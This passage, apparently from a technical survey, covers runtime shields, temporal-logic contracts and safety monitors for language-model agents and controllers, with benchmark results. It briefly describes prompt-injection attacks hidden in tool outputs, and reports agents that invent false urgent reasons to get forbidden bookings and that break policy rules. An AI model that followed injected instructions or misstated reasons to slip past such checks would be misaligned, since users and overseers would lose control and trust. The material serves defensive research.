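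ContrAgent lists the agent's open duties at the end of a session and records a failure if the agent leaves them undone. An engineer can also tighten the rule to G(refund → X confirmation), which requires the confirmation to be the agent's next action rather than to happen eventually. The shield then rejects any other action and prompts the agent for the confirmation, but the agent can still end the session without complying.

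Each contract also specifies what happens after a violation. By default, ContrAgent blocks the call, but it can instead redirect it to a safe one or escalate to a person. The agent receives the reason and, where possible, the required next step, such as checking the refund policy first. If a tool's *result* violates an assumption, ContrAgent can withhold it from the agent, but this doesn't reverse what the tool has done.

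### ContrAgent on four benchmarks

Xiao and Liu list an affiliation with Sponsio Labs, a company that makes software for enforcing contracts on agents, and the ContrAgent code began as a version of that software. They therefore have a commercial interest in the results.

The only live test used SOPBench, which has customer-service procedures in seven fields. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks per field.

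| Method | Completed permitted tasks | Blocked forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse too often, especially when the procedure was long. With ten or more constraints, the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks, compared with 100% under ContrAgent. On the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent's success on permitted tasks fell to 68%, since completing them depends on the agent's own ability.

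Xiao and colleagues also replayed 5,435 unsafe runs recorded with 23 models, and the same contracts caught only 75.1% of them. Correcting every error in the most influential proposition would have raised this only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining gap to missing coverage in the contracts. *Sapien* (2026) presents another policy language, in which a policy describes the permitted sequences of calls and the engine blocks any call that doesn't extend one of them. This makes the engine more likely to block unforeseen hazards, but also unforeseen harmless steps.

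The other three benchmarks used recorded runs:

- *AgentDojo* hides an attacker's instructions in emails, search results and other tool outputs. Across 22 models, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Contracts derived from the attacks reduced it to 1.7%, but the researchers tested them on those same attacks. Most of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others succeeded through the text of its reply.
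- *R-Judge* contains 571 records of agent behaviour, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent found 87.0% of the unsafe ones, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct.
- *τ²-bench* is a successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the field, but it never did so without breaking a rule at least once.

The last result depends heavily on one rule, which forbids messaging the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks that Claude 3.7 completed in all four attempts with no violations was 59%, 26% and 19% in the three fields. In a single compliance score, a formatting breach can therefore count the same as an unauthorised payment.

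### Telling the agent what to do next

An agent that learns only that a call is forbidden may keep proposing it. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour with several existing guards. The paper's own shield blocks unsafe calls and suggests a compliant one.

In one example, MENTOR enforces a travel manual with three rules. The agent must check the distance before booking, must not book flights under 500 kilometres, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and economy is full. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything. If the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance first. If the agent later requests business class without a valid reason, a solver finds a permitted value, economy, and MENTOR suggests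 that instead.

MENTOR has a very simple model of the environment. It translates the rules into a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses the result. From this game it computes a strategy template, like the one the shield in *Follow the STARs* uses, which marks unsafe calls and calls that make progress. A language model must first convert free-text results into labels such as "500 kilometres or more", and a wrong label can lead to a wrong verdict.

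The game treats "done" as a call, so ending the session while a duty is open counts as an unsafe action that MENTOR can block. This is stronger than a reminder, but it can't force the agent to act. An agent that never makes the booking would otherwise keep the session open indefinitely, so MENTOR stops blocking "done" once the agent has made a set number of calls.

The table gives results from October 2026 for two commercial models. A task counts only if all five attempts succeeded. The first figure is without MENTOR and the second is with it.

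| Field | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% / 77% | 64% / 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% / 63% | 58% / 72% |
| Retail | 21% / 40% | 23% / 26% |
| Airline | 34% / 61% | 55% / 64% |

Each field has only 43 to 57 tasks, and the standard errors are 5 to 8 percentage points, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. With the open-weight model Gemma 4, success in the operations field was 51% without a guard, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. Because Anand and colleagues used the same procedure to produce both guards' rules, the guidance probably explains much of the difference.

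### Half-finished tasks

Blocking an action does not complete the task or undo the steps already taken. Suppose an airline agent cancels a customer's flight to book another, and the shield then blocks the new booking because the payment method is not allowed. Every executed call conforms to the rules, yet the customer has no flight. A rule that the agent must verify the payment method before cancelling would prevent this case. In general, the specification should require such checks before the first step that the agent can't reverse, and include a way to undo each step that it can.

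Elkoussy and Perez warn that blocking or stopping partway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state, and that the right response may be to roll back or call a person. Their experiments, on artificial arithmetic tasks, compared two responses to rule violations across seven models. The first blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it unchanged, which raised compliance in five models. The second ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, which left three models less compliant than with no enforcement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a compliance score of 0.60 without enforcement, 0.87 with warnings and 0.53 with forced stops. A forced stop prevents the agent from recovering and completing the remaining required steps.

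### Intervening on predicted risk

If stopping late could cause harm, the shield can intervene before the agent reaches an unsafe state. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving the kitchen does not itself break this rule, so a check of that action alone would allow it.

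ProbGuard learns from recorded runs how the agent usually behaves. It reduces each moment to a few true-or-false facts, such as "stove on" and "agent in kitchen", and counts how often each combination follows another. In one example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, which gives a probability of 17%. ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every possible transition, so that a transition missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero.

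ProbGuard uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will remain safe. If the chance is 86% and the threshold is 90%, it intervenes. It can stop the task, or add a warning to the prompt and let the agent plan again. The table shows the results for a household agent running on GPT-4o mini.

| Intervention | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
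| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn and plan again | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the 90% threshold, warning the agent preserved far more of its usefulness than stopping it, but resulted in more than five times as many unsafe runs. A designer could combine the two by warning the agent first and stopping it if the risk remains high.

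Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the predictions on a driving system that does not use a language model. ProbGuard warned of violations up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but only at a threshold of 70%, where it also raised an alarm in every safe run. At 30% it raised no false alarms and warned between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead. The shortest of these warnings would not give a backup time to brake.

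The researchers used only 30 recorded runs per scenario. By their calculation, keeping the error in the predicted probability below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence requires at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for the household agent, and sometimes far more. The calculation also assumes that the few recorded facts include everything relevant to what happens next. If the agent is more likely to forget the stove after a phone call, but no proposition records the call, more data will not correct the prediction.

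Even an accurate prediction from ProbGuard gives the risk under the agent's usual behaviour, whereas the probabilistic shields for known environments calculate the risk under the safest possible behaviour. A 14% chance of disaster could mean that the agent often forgets to switch off a stove, or that a fire has a 14% chance of starting whatever the agent does now. ProbGuard's number is the same in both cases, but a warning could remove the danger only in the first.

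## Checking that the specification says what was meant

A shield enforces the formula an engineer wrote, including any mistakes in it. Before anyone relies on the shield, a reviewer can run five checks on the specification, starting with those that need only software. A small example shows what each check can find.

A hospital wants a backup for a delivery robot whose charging bay is in a corridor. The robot must stop whenever someone is close, and whenever the fire alarm sounds it must leave the corridor within ten steps. An engineer writes:

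G(person → X stopped) ∧ (alarm → F≤10 ¬corridor)

### Realisability and rules that never apply

The first check is whether the specification is realisable, meaning that some strategy can satisfy it. A synthesis tool solves the game from the starting state, with the robot in its bay and the alarm off. The hospital's formula passes because a robot that never moves satisfies it.

Next, the reviewer checks whether any rule holds trivially. One way is to delete each rule in turn and have a solver compare the runs that the specification allows before and after. Deleting the alarm rule changes nothing. Without a G in front, the rule applies only to the first step, when the alarm is always off, so the robot may stay in the corridor through every fire. The engineer adds the missing "always":

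G(person → X stopped) ∧ G(alarm → F≤10 ¬corridor)

The specification has to be checked for realisability again after any change, and this draft fails the check. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) explains that when a specification is unrealisable, the environment can force a violation whatever the system does. The environment's plan for doing this is called a counter-strategy, and a tool can print it. Here, someone stands next to the robot from the first step, the alarm sounds, and the person doesn't move. The robot has to both stop for the person and leave because of the alarm.

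The counter-strategy shows that nobody decided which rule takes priority. That decision is the hospital's to make, but the engineer can also remove the error message by adding an assumption.

### Assumptions that the robot can break

Suppose the engineer assumes that nobody is close to the robot during an alarm:

G(alarm → ¬person)

In the model, an alarm lasts at least 60 steps and the robot can leave the corridor in four, so the specification is now realisable. But it is useless in an evacuation, because the first person to pass close to the robot breaks the assumption, and from then on the formula requires nothing, not even stopping for people.

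A solver can check whether the assumptions can hold at all. If they can't, every controller satisfies the specification. This assumption passes, because it holds in any run without an alarm. Xiao and colleagues apply a similar test to contracts for language-model agents, and also require each contract to be consistent. They count a contract as consistent if some behaviour either keeps the guarantee or breaks the assumption, so a contract with an impossible guarantee is still consistent if its assumption can fail. A reviewer should therefore also check that some run satisfies both the assumption and the guarantee.

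*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) uses a sharper test called well-separation analysis, which replaces all the system's rules with an impossible goal. If the system can still win the game, it can only be by making the assumptions fail. Suppose the hospital's model includes a waiting area where somebody always sits. Once the alarm sounds, the robot can drive there, which breaks the assumption and ends all its duties. A synthesis algorithm accepts any winning strategy, so it may return this one. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) proposes controllers that instead give the environment a chance to meet every assumption, and keep as many guarantees as possible when some assumptions fail.

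Without the waiting area in the model, the assumption would pass this test too, although people would still crowd the corridor. Somebody who knows the hospital has to reject it. Suppose the staff decide that during an alarm the robot may creep past people at low speed:

G((person ∧ ¬alarm) → X stopped) ∧ G((person ∧ alarm) → X slow) ∧ G(alarm → F≤10 ¬corridor)

This draft is realisable if the robot can creep out of the corridor in eight steps and people let it pass.

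### Conflicts between rules

A consistency check tests whether any run satisfies all the rules together. It is weaker than the realisability check because the rules need to be satisfiable under only some environment behaviour, but it needs no environment model, so it also works for language-model agents. If no such run exists, the solver can return an unsatisfiable core, a small set of rules that contradict one another.

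All four drafts for the hospital robot pass this check, because a run with no people and no alarm satisfies every rule:

| Draft | Realisable | Every rule has an effect | Rules consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "always" on the alarm rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Always" added | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assumption added | Yes | Yes, until the assumption fails | Yes |
| Low speed during alarms | Yes | Yes | Yes |

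To find a conflict, the reviewer has to add the situation in which the rules meet. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGuard*, give a simple case:

G(request → F granted)

G(¬granted)

F request

A run without requests satisfies the first two rules, even though they look contradictory. Adding the last rule, which requires a request at some point, makes the set inconsistent. For the second hospital draft, the reviewer would add a run in which someone stays beside the robot throughout an alarm, and the fact that a stationary robot doesn't change its position.

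The same check can expose translation errors. When Andresel and colleagues reworded "requests will not be granted" as "no request shall be granted", their language model translated this as G(¬request), which contradicts F request. The solver reported a conflict, and the core identified the mistranslated rule.

### From sensors to propositions

So far "person" has been only a name, and the solver would give the same answers for any other name. In practice, the value of "person" depends on a sensor and a threshold.

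Suppose the robot travels at 1.2 metres per second, and its scanner takes one reading per second and sets "person" to true if it detects someone within 1 metre. If the robot comes within range of a standing person just after a reading, it can cover 1.2 metres before the next one, so it can hit the person before "person" becomes true. The trace up to the collision still satisfies the formula. If the robot also needs one second after detection to brake steadily to a stop, it travels another 0.6 metres, so the scanner's range has to be more than 1.8 metres, and greater still for someone walking towards the robot.

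The reviewer should ask the same questions about every proposition. A scanner mounted at knee height may miss a patient who has fallen. If the software sets "stopped" when it sends the stop command, a robot with worn brakes can satisfy the formula while still rolling.

Specifications for software agents have similar problems. ContrAgent measures time in agent actions, not seconds, so a rule that the next action after a refund must be a confirmation doesn't limit how much time can pass between the two.

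No solver can find these errors, so finding them requires comparing the recorded labels with an independent measurement, such as video from the same corridor, and counting the misses and false alarms.

### Simulated takeovers

The last check is to run the backup policy. The most informative tests start just inside the edge of its region, where it has the least room for error. For the hospital robot, that means starting at full speed with a person at the limit of the scanner's range. Tests that start just outside the region show what happens when the guarantee no longer applies. Each test should continue until the agent has control again, because a backup can stay safe without ever finishing.

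Conner and colleagues found this kind of failure in controllers for tasks that included mobile manipulation and quadcopter flight. When an action such as planning a route failed, the controller had to retry it or do something else. Some specifications were realisable, yet the resulting controllers entered cycles from which they could never reach the goal. The researchers tried different ways of writing the retry rules, and only one gave usable controllers in all six comparisons. Their software now checks each controller for deadlocks and these cycles, and does not deploy a controller that has either.

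That search covers the controller's logic but not the physics. To include the physics, falsification software can search a simulator for scenarios that break the rules, as Müller and colleagues did for ships. Manganaris and colleagues note that falsification is good at finding bugs but gives no guarantee when it finds none.

Simulation can also reveal harm that no rule mentions. Someone watching the test would notice if the hospital robot stopped across the door of a ward and blocked a bed. But if the robot carries open containers of disinfectant that spill in a hard stop, and neither the formula nor the simulator includes the containers, the specification passes all five checks and the spill goes undetected.

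### How well people read and write formulas

Several of these checks depend on a person comparing a formula with its intended meaning. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this. Their 62 participants included members of the public and formal-methods researchers. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. A specification was valid if some plan could satisfy it and every such plan would win. Participants had to say whether each specification was valid, could be satisfied by a plan that might lose, or could not be satisfied at all.

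The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. When a specification allowed the team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Accepting such a specification is the most dangerous error for a safety reviewer, who has to notice what a rule fails to forbid.

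People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 most familiar with them were just as confident when they were wrong. Replacing the symbols with English or a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy. The task was new to everyone and the rules were about a game, so the figures don't predict how an experienced engineer would do on a familiar system. But they do make one expert's approval weak evidence that a specification says what was meant. Siu and colleagues suggest asking readers to choose between several specifications and showing them example runs, but they tested neither idea.

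In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied people who had already learned LTL. They used answers from 90 students to identify likely misconceptions, then tested three more groups with questions about lights on a panel or the parts of a locomotive. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
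| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was a missing "always", the same fault as in the first hospital draft. Another common mistake was G(red) U (¬red). Under the usual definition of "until", this formula means only "the red light is off now". A consistency check would therefore pass it, although Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable.

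### Translation by language models

Language models can write the formulas instead, and three studies from 2026 measured how often they get them right. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa) tested six models on requirements from real software documents. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues) translated random formulas into English and tested whether models could recover the originals. Andresel and colleagues tested small models that a company can run on its own computers.

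| Study | Test | Best model | Correct at the first attempt | How the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 requirements, five attempts each | GPT-5.2 | 83% | By hand |
| Bayat and colleagues | 5,900 sentences | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | Software test for logical equivalence |
| Andresel and colleagues | 36 difficult sentences | Qwen2.5-14B with added tools | 50% | Match with an expert's reading |

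The rates aren't comparable, since each depends on the difficulty of the test and the definition of "correct". Andresel and colleagues' figure rises to 64% if other plausible readings count as correct. For example, "The system shall eventually reach a safe state" could mean that it must do so once or repeatedly. Bayat and colleagues used formulas with up to 80 symbols, which few engineers would write, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew. They also had to rewrite 29% of the paraphrased sentences, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points, so many apparent errors came from the wording of the English sentences.

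The kind of error matters more than the rate. Newcomb and Ochoa's hardest requirement allows a manual override except under two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. Only 17% of first attempts were correct. GPT-5 mini wrote a formula of this form:

G((automatic ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override)

This permits the override when neither condition holds but does not forbid it when one does. Of the 450 formulas in the study, 23 could be true while the requirement was violated. Another 29 errors were badly formed propositions. For example, some models defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as separate propositions, which lets a solver treat both as true at once.

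Language models can also miss time relations. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o found 98.5% of the propositions in 112 aerospace requirements, but in one example it read "unless" as a simple "not" where the text meant "until". Newer models will probably make fewer such mistakes. But even a perfect translator can't determine which reading of an ambiguous sentence the hospital intended.

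Kamath and colleagues judged translated rules by how an agent behaved under them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules for Agent-C from the shop's policies, a list of tools and an example rule. With these rules, an agent running on Qwen3-8B followed the policy in every ordinary shop task and completed 42.1% of those tasks, the same results as with the hand-written rules. The researchers did not report how many individual rules were correct, and they did not test the generated rules on the cases in which customers demanded something forbidden.

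One generated rule has a flaw that such a test can miss. Six of its clauses each require the agent to read the customer's details before making a certain kind of change, such as cancelling an order. Kamath and colleagues describe these clauses as additional checks, but the rule joins them with "or", and each clause holds automatically if the agent never makes that kind of change. So the group can fail only if the agent makes all six kinds of change without reading the details first. Deleting clauses one group at a time, as in the triviality check, would show that these six almost never have an effect.

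Bayat and colleagues guard against mistranslation by using fixed rules to turn each formula back into English and asking the user to confirm the result. This catches some errors, but participants in the capture-the-flag study did no better with English than with symbols. Example runs may be a better test. If two independent translations differ, software can find a run that one allows and the other forbids, and the person who stated the requirement can say whether that run should be allowed.

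### What a reviewer should ask for

- *For every rule*, the original requirement in English, with example runs that the rule should allow and forbid. Someone other than the rule's author should choose them, and at least one run should violate this rule and no other.
- *For every assumption*, the name of a person with knowledge of the site who has confirmed it, and a description of what the backup does when it fails.
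- *For the whole specification*, the realisability result together with the environment model, and the consistency results for situations in which several triggers coincide.
- *For every proposition*, the sensor or software that sets it, the threshold, the delay, and the rates of misses and false alarms under working conditions.
- *For the backup*, records of takeovers from the edge of its region through to the return of control, including every failed run.
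- *For machine-written formulas*, the model and prompt, the method of judging correctness, and the disagreements between independent translations.
- *For the hazards*, a list by people who have not read the formula, showing which rule covers each hazard and which hazards no rule covers.

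## What happens when the specification is incomplete

The hospital robot passes all five checks but still spills disinfectant, because no rule covers the containers it carries. Omitting a hazard is one of four ways a specification can be incomplete, and a running system can detect only some of the four.

| Gap | Example | What a running system can detect |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard that no rule covers | The robot spills disinfectant in a hard stop | Nothing |
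| A false assumption about the environment | A submarine's oxygen falls twice as fast as the model allows | The first step that the model rules out, if a sensor measures the quantity |
| Two duties that conflict in an unforeseen state | A mine has high water, which requires pumping, and methane, which forbids it | That no action satisfies every rule |
| A state with no safe action | A car is 24 metres from the cliff and needs 25 to stop | That the state is outside the winning region |

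The spill changes no proposition, so the trace is the same as that of a run without a spill. Training can also make an unstated hazard more likely. If hard stops save time, an agent that learns from reward will make more of them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, warns of this problem with any simplified measure of harm, which may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises for it.

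An assumption about single steps fails at a definite moment, but no finite run can refute an assumption that something happens infinitely often. Georgescu and colleagues assume that the methane in their mine clears for two steps in a row infinitely often, so when the wait has been long, their software can only issue a warning.

When duties conflict, deciding which one matters more may leave an acceptable option, but it does not help in the case of the car at 24 metres.

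### Why the guarantee lapses

In the water tank game, Alshiekh and colleagues send every run that departs from the environment model to a single "paradise state" and count it as a win for the shield. If such runs counted as losses, the environment could win any game by doing something the model rules out, and no specification would be realisable.

This convention affects the finished shield as well as the proof. The shield allows every action that leads to a winning state, and a run that enters the paradise state never leaves it. Suppose the valve is closed and a leak drains 2 litres in one second, when the model allows at most 1. From then on, the shield allows every valve setting, even if somebody repairs the leak. One faulty reading from the level sensor could have the same effect.

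The correctness proof establishes only that the model will fail before the specification does. The basic construction includes no response to this failure, but because the model fails first, an engineer can treat entry into the paradise state as an alarm and add a response, such as a predefined fallback.

The arrow in a GR(1) formula has a similar effect, since a failed assumption cancels the duties on the other side.

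### The mine pump

Georgescu and colleagues' mine pump example shows how a false assumption can make two rules conflict. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and the specification assumes that these conditions never happen together. If they do, running the pump breaks one rule and leaving it off breaks the other.

In their simulation, high water starts at 10 units and the level cannot exceed 18. Up to 2 units flow in at each step, and the pump removes 6. Methane has a 25% chance of clearing at each step, so it stays for four steps on average. The agent pays for electricity, at a price that switches between 1 and 4, and is penalized for turning the pump on or off and for high water. It can save money by pumping early while electricity is cheap.

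The researchers trained agents in a mine where the assumption held, then evaluated them in one where it could fail.

### Repairing the specification during a run

Their method, RepairRL, first posted in November 2025, changes the specification while the agent is operating:

1. A checker compares each step with the assumptions and detects that high water and methane have occurred together.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they allow the observed run. Here it can simply delete the one that failed.
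3. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still fulfil its duties. It cannot, and the tool returns a counter-strategy in which high water and methane coincide.
4. The learning program weakens a duty so that this counter-strategy no longer defeats the system. The pumping rule becomes G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump).
5. The tool computes a new winning region, and the shield switches to it.

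Step 4 may take several rounds. The program tries small changes first and gives up a duty entirely only if every milder change fails.

The table shows the evaluation results. Rewards are negative because they consist of costs, and the averages for the learning agents cover ten training runs.

| Controller | Reward | Runs that kept the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | −821 | 0% |
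| Fixed controller, repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Agent with a shield for one rule only (two versions) | −669 and −814 | 0% |
| Agent with a shield for both rules, inactive during conflicts | −747 | 0% |
| Agent with RepairRL | −765 | 100% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | −780 | 1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 1% |

The last two methods have no shield and instead train the agent to keep its violations below a limit. In the training mine they followed the rules in every run, but they failed almost completely once the assumption was false. The shield that was inactive during conflicts also failed, because it let the agent run the pump while methane was present. RepairRL followed the rules at a much lower cost than the fixed controller, and it overrode 19% of the agent's actions.

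Georgescu and colleagues also tested RepairRL on Seaquest, where the submarine has 64 units of oxygen and normally uses one per step. In the evaluation, the submarine used two per step once the supply fell to 48. After RepairRL deleted an assumption, the duties were no longer realisable, so it dropped the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels.

The arithmetic supports this choice. The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step and the levels are at depths of 24, 44, 68 and 92, so the round trips take 12, 22, 34 and 46 steps. A full tank lasts 64 steps at the normal rate, which is enough for every level. At the doubled rate, which is permanent under the specification, it lasts 32 steps, which is enough for only the two shallowest levels.

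| Agent | Reward in training | Reward in evaluation | Evaluation runs that never ran out of oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 142 | 0 | 0% |
| Shield that considers only the oxygen level | 377 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Shield from the original specification | 224 | 0 | 0% |
| Shield from the repaired specification | 262 | 76 | 100% |
| RepairRL | 225 | 59 | 100% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 20 | 20 | 100% |
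| PPO-Lagrangian | 20 | 22 | 100% |

The constrained-learning methods never ran out of oxygen, but they were so cautious that they scored little. Their disadvantage is clear in training, but in the evaluation the gap between RepairRL and PPO-Lagrangian is only about one and a half standard errors over five training runs, so it could be due to chance.

### Which duty gives way

The success rates measure compliance with the repaired rules, so a perfect score means only that the shield enforced the rules that remained. Some change to the mine's rules was unavoidable, because the original ones cannot all be satisfied when they conflict. In Seaquest, the success rate counts only the oxygen rule, so dropping two rescue goals does not lower it.

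Georgescu and colleagues weaken the pumping rule on the grounds that pumping in methane is highly dangerous. This is sensible, but the algorithm as they print it receives only the specification and the failed run, and neither ranks the dangers. They require the new assumptions to fit the observed run, the new specification to be realisable, and no assumption or duty to become stricter. The opposite repair meets all these conditions too:

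G((methane ∧ ¬highwater) → X ¬pump)

It would let the pump run in methane whenever the water is high.

The researchers reply that each repair is explicit. The software keeps a readable record of which assumption failed and which duties it weakened in response, whereas in an ordinary synthesised controller the assumptions are hidden. People can use the record to correct a bad choice, but unless someone has to approve the repair, the new shield may already be in control by the time anyone reads the record.

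The Seaquest test also required more foresight than the idea of repair suggests. The full specification already has a variable for a faster rate of oxygen loss, a rule that the faster rate is two units per step, and assumptions that this rate will not begin at any oxygen level. The repair deleted one of these assumptions and did not have to infer how fast the oxygen was falling.

An engineer who could define that variable could also have built the cautious shield from the start. That shield did at least as well as RepairRL in both environments, although the differences are within the margin of error. In the mine, engineers could have used the repaired pumping rule from the start without any disadvantage, because it requires the same thing as the original rule as long as high water and methane never coincide. Repair is most useful for failures that engineers did not foresee but can still describe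 with the existing variables, and neither experiment tests such a failure.

### When the repair comes too late

A repair can start only after an assumption has failed, and the system has to act while the software computes. Georgescu and colleagues say that the repeated search can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. An Atari emulator can be paused during the search, but in a mine at the highest inflow, the water rises from 10 units to 18 in four steps if the pump is off.

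A submarine at depth 92 has 48 units of oxygen left when its oxygen starts to fall faster. Surfacing takes 23 steps and uses 46 units, so if the submarine waits even one step, it reaches the surface with no oxygen left.

If the faster loss started at 40 units instead, no repair could save a submarine at that depth. The original shield would have allowed it there, because at the normal rate it needs only 23 units to surface. The repaired specification would still be realisable for a submarine that starts at the surface and stays in shallower water.

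This example contradicts the paper's corollary that the current state always lies in the new winning region. The conditions on a repair do not imply this, because a specification can be realisable from the start of a run but not from the current state. The problem does not arise in the experiment, since 48 units are just enough from the greatest depth.

### Deciding in advance

Engineers can make some of these decisions before deployment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a "rulebook" for a self-driving car, in which some rules rank above others. If no action satisfies them all, the car breaks the lowest-ranked rule it can. In the mine, the people responsible can settle the conflict by ranking the methane rule above the pumping rule, rather than leaving the choice to a search algorithm.

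A rulebook may leave some pairs of rules unranked, so conflicts between them remain unresolved. A fixed ranking can also be too simple. For example, a ban on running a pump when methane is present may deserve priority over keeping equipment dry, but not over saving miners whom the water is about to trap.

Synthesis can also allow for brief failures of an assumption. For the water tank, suppose the inflow could jump from 2 to 4 litres for one second each time the valve opens. Up to 8 litres could then flow in before the valve may close, so the shield would have to stop the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 91 litres, instead of 93. The monitor would also have to record whether the surge had already happened, which would raise the number of working states from 600 to 900. The designer still has to state how large the failures can be and how often they occur. This approach would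 not resolve the mine's conflict, because the two rules are incompatible if water and methane are both high for even one step.

The adaptive shield of Feng and colleagues uses a conservative default. It starts from worst-case bounds and becomes less restrictive as measurements tighten them, whereas the repair in Seaquest shrinks the winning region during the run. Feng and colleagues require a proof that tighter bounds, such as those a train's shield gets by measuring the track, can never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The conservative default reduces performance until the measurements arrive, and it covers only unknowns that the engineer has named and bounded. If the track is steeper than the model's worst case, the guarantee no longer holds, as with the water tank.

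A person can handle situations that no rule anticipates, if there is time. An office agent can usually wait for a person's answer. But if a driver needs ten seconds to take over a car moving at 20 metres per second, the car travels 200 metres first, so it needs an automatic fallback for those ten seconds.

### A backup for when the world model fails

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes systems with three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the AI's output against both. It advises designers to assume that the system will meet situations unlike those it was built for, and therefore to watch for signs that the world model is wrong and disable the AI if they appear. Disabling the AI can itself be dangerous, as when it is controlling a moving car, so the system also needs a trustworthy backup that brings it to a safe state.

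The self-driving car's backup has its own specification, narrower than the main one, and its own world model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Monitors check the main model's assumptions during the drive and should trigger the backup before a failure becomes dangerous.

This arrangement helps only if the backup does not depend on the assumption that failed. The car near the cliff needs 25 metres to stop on a dry road. If ice cuts its braking force to a quarter, it needs 100 metres. A monitor that detects the ice 26 metres from the edge would hand control to a backup that relies on the same grip and cannot stop the car in time.

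The paper also shows how to account for uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 10,000 steps is only about 37%. Somebody still has to estimate ε, and the formula doesn't cover hazards missing from the specification.

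### Can anyone write down every harm?

Dickson (*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, 2024) doubts that such methods will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats, because proofs apply to simplified descriptions of the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the related objection that the three-part design only moves the problem, since somebody must now show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

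*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can support a guarantee without being exact. For instance, it may state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting its exact value. The post adds that a monitor can catch many of the remaining errors. Its example is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate this is, but a monitor could compare the simulation with the real ball and switch to a backup if they diverge.

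These replies deal with false assumptions better than with unstated hazards. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* explains why with an example from software. Engineers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. It would be much harder to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Each message it sends may be harmless on its own, and the proof would have to cover every way a sequence of them might break any other system. The commenter asks how anyone could even *state* that requirement.

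The commenter was replying to Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark and had argued earlier in the thread that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified. For the database server, this would mean proving that no sequence of messages can break it. Such proofs could protect infrastructure that engineers can rebuild, but not older systems, and Omohundro expects the transition to be difficult.

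*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also narrows the task by letting a specification list the states that are unacceptable in one setting instead of describing everything people value. The verifier can then check only whether the backup could still recover, which is easier than proving that the AI's whole plan is safe. But "recover" means returning to states that the specification defines as safe, so if the specification omits spills, the hospital robot could recover and still leave disinfectant all over the corridor.

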